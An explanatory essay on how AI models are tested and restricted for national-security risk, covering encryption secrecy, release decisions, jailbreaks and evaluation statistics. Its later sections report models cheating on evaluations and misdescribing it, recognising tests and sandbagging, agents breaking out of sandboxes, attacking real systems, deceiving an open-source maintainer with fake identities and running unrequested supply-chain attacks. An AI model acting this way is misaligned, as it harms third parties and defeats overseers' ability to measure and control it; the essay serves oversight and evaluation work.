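Suppose an agency's messages must stay secret for ten years, switching to new encryption takes one year, and an attack on the old encryption becomes practical in five. Messages sent just before the switch will then be readable six years too soon. Switching faster would put fewer messages at risk, but it wouldn't protect those that a foreign intelligence service has already copied. The NSA says that adversaries are collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

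Because of the secrecy, outsiders don't know z or which systems have the problem. An organisation that can afford only one upgrade this year has to guess which one to make. The joint statement promises information to operators of critical infrastructure, but The Paypers found no timelines, technical requirements or details of the affected cryptography in it. Without those, some organisations will probably replace safe methods and leave a vulnerable one in place. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) quotes experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but also advised moving quickly.

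### What secrecy protects and what it costs

The NSA's decision to withhold the details of the encryption discoveries is understandable. A researcher who finds a flaw in one program usually warns its maker privately and publishes after a fix, often within about 90 days. But a weakness in a common encryption method affects thousands of products, and replacing the method everywhere takes years. Even naming the method could help attackers, because a team with a strong model would know that an attack exists and where to look for it.

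Each additional reader also adds a chance of a leak. If every organisation briefed has an independent probability q of losing the secret, the chance that at least one of n organisations does so is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If each company briefed had a 1% chance of exposing the findings, an invented figure, the risk of exposure would be about 6% with six companies and 87% with 200. Real organisations vary in how well they protect secrets, and an intelligence service would target the weakest. The calculation still explains why an agency might brief only a few companies whose upgrades protect many customers, as it seems to have done here, and give everyone else only instructions.

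Details withheld from the public can still be stolen. CBS News points out that attackers might steal any code-breaking method the laboratories discover, and Anthropic has admitted that its defences are not sufficient against the most advanced state hackers. If a rival state stole such a method, most of the organisations at risk would not know what to replace.

The public guidance also gives clues. Before the press reports appeared, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda suggested that the problem might lie in a widely used family of 256-bit elliptic-curve methods. Cornelißen says the later reports neither confirm nor refute this, but that it fits the claim that RSA-2048 is unaffected. Foreign intelligence services employ cryptographers who can make the same guess, so secrecy will probably delay a capable state much less than a criminal.

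Secrecy can also leave errors uncorrected. SecureBio and RAND could correct the first explanation of Active Site's laboratory results because they had the participants' transcripts and notebooks. If the trial had been secret, that explanation might still be accepted. A score alone would not have been enough to reveal the error. Sayash Kapoor, who researches tests of AI agents, told AP that a tester who sees only an agent's final result can miss a large mistake in the steps before it.

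Even a few independent reviewers can help. Suppose that one report in ten contains a serious error and that each reviewer has a 50% chance of catching it. Three reviewers working independently would cut the share of reports issued with a serious error from 10% to about 1.3%. The reviewers could be cleared scientists at another agency or in an allied government rather than the public. The British assessment that the encryption discovery was valid is a modest example. But reviewers who all work for intelligence services may miss the same errors.

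Other developers that haven't heard about the discoveries may not know that their own models could repeat them, and so have no reason to restrict that ability. This matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. Google received a briefing on the encryption discoveries. The reports don't mention one for Meta. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was listed in some versions of the companies' joint statement but not in others.

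The NSA could warn such developers without giving them the attack. It could test their models and tell them only whether each one reproduced the discovery, or it could give them a list of cryptographic problems to keep away from users until a certain date. The list would have to include enough harmless problems to hide the important one, and the developers would have to accept some restrictions for reasons they couldn't check. Without a warning, only the developers that made the discovery or were briefed on it know what to restrict.

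## What a finding changes before release

No federal law requires a specific response when a test shows that an AI model is dangerous or that its safeguards are flawed. The developer can repair the fault, strengthen a filter, restrict access to the model, delay the release or change nothing, and there are public cases of each.

| Response | Example | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a fault | ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | OpenAI |
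| Strengthen a filter | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, while a government order kept the model offline |
| Release to fewer users | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Anthropic |
| Release to fewer users | GPT-5.6, June 2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request |
| Delay | GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | OpenAI |
| Change nothing | Fable 5, between a reported jailbreak and the government's order | Anthropic, by the administration's account |

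### Repairs after government tests

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of faults that CAISI and UK AISI had found in their products.

CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and carries out tasks for a user. It found two previously unknown security flaws that, under some conditions, could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they were logged in. The full attack worked about half the time. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them. CAISI had seen the product early but attacked the released version, so customers already had the agent when OpenAI fixed the flaws.

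CAISI's testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker and found a way to exploit them only after more analysis. A team with a few days' access might have stopped at the first conclusion.

UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. From May to August 2025, the institute attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforces its rules against users, or trained its classifiers further. OpenAI did not say how long these fixes took.

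By the end, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, meaning techniques that get past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. But developing one triggered so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker. OpenAI had switched off account bans for the testers. It had also let them read its monitoring models' reasoning, so they could find some faults that outsiders would probably have missed.

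Anthropic gave US CAISI and UK AISI early versions of the classifiers that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The testers found several ways to disguise harmful requests so that the classifiers didn't recognise them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the company patched some of these weaknesses. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, and Anthropic restructured the safeguards instead of blocking only that one technique. The company did not say how long the repairs took.

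The one-day repair is a poor guide to how fast developers can fix safeguards. An engineer can fix an ordinary software flaw with a small change and check the result the same day. To fix a classifier that misses disguised requests, developers have to train it on new examples and then check that it hasn't started blocking innocent requests.

Both accounts come from the companies. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute confirmed their part in the work but mostly referred readers to the companies' posts. Neither company published the jailbreaks' success rates before and after the repairs or a list of findings it had decided not to fix, so outsiders can tell that the tests led to changes but not how much safer the products became.

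### OpenAI's levels and the Astra decision

A dangerous capability is harder to act on than a hole in a filter, because customers may pay for the same skill. OpenAI deals with this by defining capability levels in advance and setting duties for each.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model is rated High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. A High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

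In cyber, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

Two OpenAI models from 2026 show where the company sets its threshold. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company rated High, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack by itself. GPT-6 Astra was able to produce one. In expert-led tests, it took over a hardened browser, escaped the isolation meant to contain such a break-in, and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

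OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, and announced this the next day. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it was pausing internal work on the model that didn't meet new, stricter security requirements, including isolated test environments, limited network access and better protection of the weights. The precautionary threshold served its purpose, because OpenAI acted 25 days before it had enough evidence to be sure.

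On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra Critical, the first model to reach that level, and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. The rollout began two days later with selected organisations, and Axios reported that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

The version most customers got reviews code for security problems and writes fixes, but refuses more advanced requests, such as building a sample attack on a flaw, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI limited the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

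OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In the company's own tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Classifiers and account monitoring could still stop requests that the model didn't refuse. OpenAI warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

It is hard to say how much of the delay the cyber finding caused. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Astra took no part in that attack, but the pause covered some of its training. Without either event, Astra might have come out days or weeks earlier.

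OpenAI made the decision alone. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and no outsider has to agree. No published number defines "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI promised in August to have government agencies test Astra, but its September announcement includes no results from them. The framework probably did affect OpenAI's actions, since the company held back work on a valuable product and limited the product's functions. But a Critical rating didn't prevent release, and readers can't check OpenAI's judgement that the remaining risk was small enough.

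### One model under two names

Anthropic had already restricted the release of a model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. Because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, the company gave access only to selected organisations. The programme, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

This gives defenders a head start, but only those on the list. Many smaller firms and public bodies run the same vulnerable software and have to wait for someone else to fix it. Restricting release after a bad finding also costs the company sales.

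In June, Anthropic made a newer, more capable model more widely available by releasing it as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Capability tests of the underlying model are therefore relevant to both products, but each set of safeguards needs its own tests.

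Fable 5's classifiers block requests that are clearly harmful and requests that could be for attack or defence. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. The margin makes small failures less dangerous, because a user who gets slightly past the filter will usually reach only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that customers would complain.

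OpenAI and Google have adopted similar arrangements. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* notes that all three companies now reserve the versions with the strongest cyber capabilities for vetted users, so the versions ordinary businesses can buy are deliberately less capable than what the developers know their models can do.

### The suspension of Fable 5

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 three days after its launch on 9 June. Before the launch, the government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

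The Commerce Department's order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and led the company to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone. The British government had helped test the model, but the US government alone issued the order.

The cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

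David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the government acted only after Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and already known, and said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried could produce the same sample attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

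If that comparison is right, the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift, because they could get the same help elsewhere without one. The argument is strong, but Anthropic made the comparison itself while trying to get its product back on sale, and the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. Officials could reasonably have worried about what a more persistent attacker might get by the same route, but that worry would justify a quick retest more easily than a worldwide shutdown.

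CAISI's part in the order is unclear, and no published assessment settles the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that such assessments were CAISI's job, S&P Global (2026) reported. Yet Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The centre may have found the model dangerous despite good safeguards, or officials may have acted before it had finished.

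Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 came back first, for a set of American organisations that the government approved on 26 June. It had the weaker safeguards, but its users were few and known. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

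The stronger filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. Suppose that customers send a million coding requests, of which 100 are harmful. The old filter blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, while the new filter blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 3% of the harmless ones. The new filter therefore stops nine more harmful requests and blocks about 20,000 more harmless ones. This may be worthwhile if one of the nine would have led to an attack on a hospital, but not if any free model would have answered all nine.

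To make such judgements less arbitrary, Anthropic proposed grading jailbreaks on four points: how much capability the user gains over existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first two. It seems to have needed little skill, so it might score higher on the third. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scale. An agreed scale would at least have narrowed the dispute, because both sides would have had to say which scores they disagreed about.

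### Who can stop a release

The Commerce Department had no general power to block AI models, but it took Fable 5 off the market with an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the Fable 5 case was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

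Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the authority partly plausible. Export law covers technology, which clearly includes a model's weights. But customers who use a model online never receive the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted whether existing law was enough.

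Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter applied to foreigners of every nationality, but the rule it cited covers military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China. The department may reply that foreign companies can copy much of a model's ability by collecting its answers, but the essay points out that earlier regulations don't treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as an export. A company made a similar argument when it sued over the order on 23 June, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

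Even if the letter was lawful, it gave the government only limited power. It didn't forbid Anthropic from serving Americans, and a company that could verify nationality might have kept operating in the United States. Export controls are also badly suited to a model that could help an American citizen make a pathogen at home.

The government can also ask a developer to limit a release at first. In late June, OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.6 widely, but at the government's request it started with a small group of customers. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI submitted names and the government gave feedback. CAISI did further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. The general release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one.

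Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide on their own releases. That is formally correct, but OpenAI received the request two weeks after its rival lost two products to an export order. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, calls the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. That seems fair, although OpenAI's agreement doesn't show what would have happened if it had refused.

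Britain has no comparable power, and UK AISI can't forbid a release. The European Union has more formal authority. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider reduce a serious systemic risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw it from the European market, and it can fine a provider that doesn't comply. But companies don't need the Commission's approval before release, and the power doesn't extend to sales elsewhere.

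The decision to hold back a dangerous model still rests mainly with its developer, and developers can rewrite their own promises. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Its reasoning is understandable, since a pause by one company does little good if others carry on. But the leading developers are usually close to one another, which is when a pledge to pause would matter most.

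Anthropic wants a law instead. Even when it protested the June order, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. A law would also bind its competitors, so no company would fall behind by stopping. Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". His department's private letter was quicker than any statutory process would have been, but it didn't give Anthropic specific details of the fault the company was supposed to fix.

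## What the tests can and cannot show

Decisions to release or restrict a model rest on test results, which are easier to trust when the model succeeds than when it fails. A success shows that the model can do the task under test conditions, but a failure may be due to the test itself.

### Weak elicitation

A model's score depends heavily on how much computing testers let it use. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* explains that UK AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per attempt on its narrow cyber tasks so that it can compare them fairly. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on the Zero Energy range used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit, according to Help Net Security. Astra solved the range in all 12 runs, but it would probably have failed each time under the 2.5 million token limit.

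In July 2026, UK AISI reported that raising limits on computing changes how capable a model looks, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the field seems to be advancing. Although a fixed limit is good for ranking models, it is therefore bad for estimating what a government could do with one, since a government can pay for more computing.

Testers can reduce the problem by raising the budget until the score stops improving. If the score is still rising when time or money runs out, they should report the last one as a minimum. Engadget reports that UK AISI did this with Zero Energy, saying the models' abilities probably exceeded what it had measured. Better supporting software or human guidance might also have improved the results.

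Developers can help too, because their engineers usually know how to get the best performance from a model. For a test of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's written reasoning, and a guide to setting it up with OpenAI's coding software. But because OpenAI had shared sensitive information, its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account before publication.

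### Small samples

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 runs. That doesn't mean its true success rate was 30%. If the true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in n runs is

P(k) = n! / (k!(n − k)!) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).

A 95% interval contains the success rates that fit the result reasonably well. At its lower end, about 7%, three or more successes in ten attempts would happen only 2.5% of the time. At its upper end, about 65%, three or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. The model might therefore have been an unreliable attacker that got lucky or one that usually succeeds.

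Ten failures in a row are also weak evidence of safety. The highest rate that fits them, using a one-sided 95% bound, comes from solving

(1 − p)^10 = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.26. An attacker with a 26% chance per attempt would have about a 78% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts.

| Result | True success rates that fit it |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Up to 26% |
| 0 of 59 | Up to 5% |
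| 0 of 299 | Up to 1% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 12 of 12 | At least 78% |

(The rows with no failures or no successes use one-sided bounds.)

These ranges matter for a decision within the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it solves a certain cyber range at least half the time. If it succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, its true success rate could still be half or more, but if it succeeds in 30 of 100, that is very unlikely.

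A hundred runs are affordable. At GPT-6 Astra's median cost and time per run on Zero Energy, they would cost about $43,000 and take 18 days with ten running at once. Finding enough people to check them may be harder. If the record of one run takes four hours to read, one reviewer would need ten working weeks to read all 100.

If testers can manage only ten runs, officials should decide how to treat unclear results before they see any. One cautious rule is to restrict a model unless the tests rule out a success rate of 50% or more. Ten runs would rule that out only if no more than one succeeded. A model with a true rate of 20% would be wrongly restricted about 62% of the time. With 100 runs, this mistake would almost never happen. The opposite rule, releasing a model unless the tests prove it dangerous, would let many dangerous models through. OpenAI took the cautious approach with GPT-6 Astra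 in August.

UK AISI has a free tool, optstop, that gives more runs to tasks where the result is still uncertain and stops early on the rest. This suits a short deadline, as long as the testers set the stopping rule in advance so that they can't stop whenever they like the score.

More runs on the same range reduce uncertainty about how well a model attacks that simulated network, but not about how it would do against others. For that, testers need more ranges. UK AISI's HiBayES, a statistical method for results with several levels, such as runs grouped within tasks, can help separate these two kinds of uncertainty.

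### Stand-in tasks and shortcuts

Every stand-in differs from the real attack, and the differences can make a test overstate or understate the threat. Zero Energy, for example, had no defenders to stop an attacker and no careless employees to exploit. UK AISI also noted that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage logins, while Zero Energy ran entirely on its own machines. In biology, the 2025 laboratory trial showed that strong written scores do not necessarily carry over to practical work.

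Testers can vary the stand-in to see which differences matter. The next version of Zero Energy will have one starting position outside the network and one inside, according to Mathur. If a model succeeds only from the inside, testers will know that getting in is the harder step for it.

A model can also pass a test without using the skill the test was meant to measure. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched online for solutions, attacked systems that weren't targets, and probed the testing software for the answer. Every model the institute checked tried to cheat at least sometimes.

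The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports how often each model attempted to cheat in 475 runs: 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. If the runs were independent, chance could easily explain the differences among the three OpenAI models, but probably not the gap between GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7. The true rates may be higher, because UK AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that can miss some.

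A model's score can depend on how testers count cheating. A hypothetical model that succeeds honestly in five of ten runs, cheats in three and fails in two would score 80% if testers count cheating as success, 50% if they count it as failure and 71% if they exclude the runs with cheating. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's measured ability depended heavily on this choice. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

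Testers can't rely on a model's own account to identify cheating. When UK AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, less than half of the answers called the attempts wrong, and the models' written reasoning often didn't mention the shortcut. The institute therefore has people read the records of runs before it publishes a capability result, and to the best of its knowledge no published score includes successful cheating. It warns that fast release schedules may not leave enough time for this checking.

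### Leaked questions and held-out data

If a model has seen test questions during training, it may remember the answers. Suppose that a share s of the questions has leaked, that the model answers all of those correctly, and that it would answer a share a of new questions correctly. Its score will be

s + (1 − s)a.

With 20% of the questions leaked and a true ability of 40%, the score is 52%.

Held-out data, meaning test material that developers don't see, prevents this. In July 2026, NIST (2026) launched a platform for such tests, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). An organisation gives NIST an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them all on the same data with the same measures. NIST plans to publish each score with its uncertainty.

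AITE illustrates the method but is not a national-security test. It began with three tasks and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the tasks concern image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST wants to expand to hundreds of tasks, including some on sensitive but unclassified government data. It cautions in its *FAQs* that performance on the current tasks shouldn't be expected to carry over to new ones.

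A threat test could use the same arrangement. A weapons laboratory could supply the questions and a neutral office could run the test, so that neither the developer nor the public saw the questions. The rankings, unlike AITE's, would probably have to stay secret.

Held-out data can also lose its value with use. If testers send questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them. Even a developer that sees only the scores can learn something by submitting many versions and keeping the best one. Testers can limit these risks by running the model on their own machines, restricting the number of submissions and replacing some questions each year. They can also compare scores on public and private questions of similar difficulty, since a much higher public score suggests that the public questions leaked into the model's training data.

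### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better, or try less hard, than it would in real use. Hiding the signs of a test is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a program). Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, worked out who one of the human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

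In a test for bad behaviour, suppose that a model recognises the test in a share r of runs and always behaves well in those. If testers observe bad behaviour in a share o of all runs, the rate in the other runs is

o / (1 − r).

An observed attack rate of 6% would mean a true rate of 12% if the model recognised half of the tests and never attacked in those, and 60% if it recognised nine out of ten. Tests can also overstate the rate, because a model that thinks its targets are fake might attack them more freely than real ones.

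Testers can estimate how often a model recognises a test by counting how often its written reasoning mentions one. These counts are minimums, because models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on a related habit, reasoning about how the answer will be graded or rewarded. In a 9 September revision, OpenAI warned that a lack of observed failures didn't establish that the model was reliable, and that readers should take its findings on test recognition into account.

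Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by basing scenarios on real incidents and removing obvious signs of a simulation. They can also report separately on the runs in which the model seemed to suspect a test. In capability tests, the worry is that a model will deliberately underperform, which is known as sandbagging. In 2025, UK AISI published a comparison of ten ways to detect it. Because sandbagging can only hide abilities, a high score obtained without cheating is still informative.

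### Keeping agents away from real systems

A cyber test has to be realistic without letting the model reach anyone outside the test. Between mid-July and early August 2026, companies and testers disclosed several cases in which agents had acted against real systems during cyber evaluations.

| Test | How the agents got out | What they reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own evaluation | They broke out of the test environment | Hugging Face's servers |
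| Anthropic's evaluations | A faulty setup left an outside firm's test environment online | Systems of three organisations |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | A faulty setup left the test environment online | A real website |
| UK AISI's evaluation | The institute had allowed internet access | Real people and online services |

The first two rows follow Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI (2026) describes the Irregular case, in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real site. The model had been told it had no internet access and attacked the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the exercise. Irregular also reported related incidents in the same test environment involving other developers.

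Only the Hugging Face case in the table involved a breakout. Stronger isolation is the natural fix for a breakout, but to catch faulty setups, someone needs to check before each test that the environment is actually offline.

UK AISI, by contrast, had chosen to allow internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in 1 of its 35 runs.

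In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of harm to anyone. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. General security monitoring detected it, since nobody had built monitoring for the test itself.

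UK AISI gives several causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed within the rules. Nobody had told the agents what they could and couldn't do online. Yet in some runs an agent went outside the task's limits even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly. Willison, a software blogger, found the attacks "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. Those conditions explain how the agents could reach real people, but UK AISI had accepted the same trade-off with earlier models and had never seen an agent try to manipulate them.

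The incident also made the test less reliable as a measurement. Later agents found and reused accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. The runs therefore weren't independent, so the interval formula for small samples doesn't apply to the result of 10 in 122.

The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is adding finer network controls, live monitoring that can block an action, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Irregular paused its evaluations and added safeguards. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope, isolation and stopping conditions of outside tests.

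These precautions make tests somewhat less realistic. UK AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access, but a real attacker can look things up and download tools. Testers can partly compensate by putting copies of common tools and documents on the isolated network.

### Attacks nobody asked for

UK AISI then used what it had learned to test for this behaviour in a simulation. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a security task, with the classifiers that normally block attacks switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people will install) on targets outside the task's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did.

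Some of this may reflect unclear instructions. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. But the model still occasionally completed such attacks after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. The institute named simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results, and thought the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation.

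Other simulated tests had the opposite result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports one that produced 34 serious warnings about GPT-6 Astra's conduct in 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 about GPT-5.6 Sol. The warnings included reading workplace messages with a login the model had found. The results can both be right, because a model may behave better in that kind of work than in a hacking exercise with its filters off.

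An attack nobody asked for is a different problem from misuse by a state. The chance of one in a given run is

P(attack) = P(the model tries) × P(it succeeds, if it tries).

A misuse test mainly measures the last term, because the tester plays the adversary and orders the attack. A model that never attacks without instructions could still be very dangerous if a hostile intelligence service used it. A reckless model with little skill would be less useful to that service, partly because it might attack the wrong targets and expose the operation. The 29.2% figure therefore does not measure uplift.

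The remedies also differ. Checking customers' identities may keep out a foreign agent, but controlling a developer's own AI agent during a test takes isolation, limited permissions and monitoring. In its September account of GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, OpenAI treated malicious users and unauthorised action by the model as separate routes to harm. Executive Order 14409's benchmark measures cyber capability, so a model's tendency to exceed its instructions may not affect whether the NSA director designates it.

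### Whether classified testing helps

Secrecy makes some of these limits easier to deal with and others harder.

| Limit | How classified testing can help | How it can hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Government hackers and weapons scientists can guide the model | The developer's uncleared engineers can't see what went wrong |
| Small samples | Hardly at all | Approved computers may be scarce, so fewer runs fit |
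| Stand-in tasks | Testers can use real designs, unknown flaws and attack records | Fewer people can check whether the task is a good substitute |
| Leaked questions | Developers can't train on questions they never see | Questions are costly to replace, so testers may reuse them |
| Test recognition | Genuine material may look less like a test | An isolated network may itself be a sign of one |
| Containment | Approved systems stay off the open internet | An agent that gets out could reach other secret systems |

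Secrecy probably helps most with the problems of stand-in tasks and leaked questions. It probably hurts sample size most, because a small team with limited hardware must also do all the checking itself. A classified result based on ten runs has the same wide confidence interval as a public one, but outsiders can't repeat the test to narrow it.

A model that exceeds its instructions is also more dangerous in classified work. The NSA has reportedly tested whether a model could break into real foreign networks, which are not sandboxed. An agent that exceeded its instructions there could attack a hospital or a neutral country's systems, and the victims would have good reason to think the United States had ordered it.
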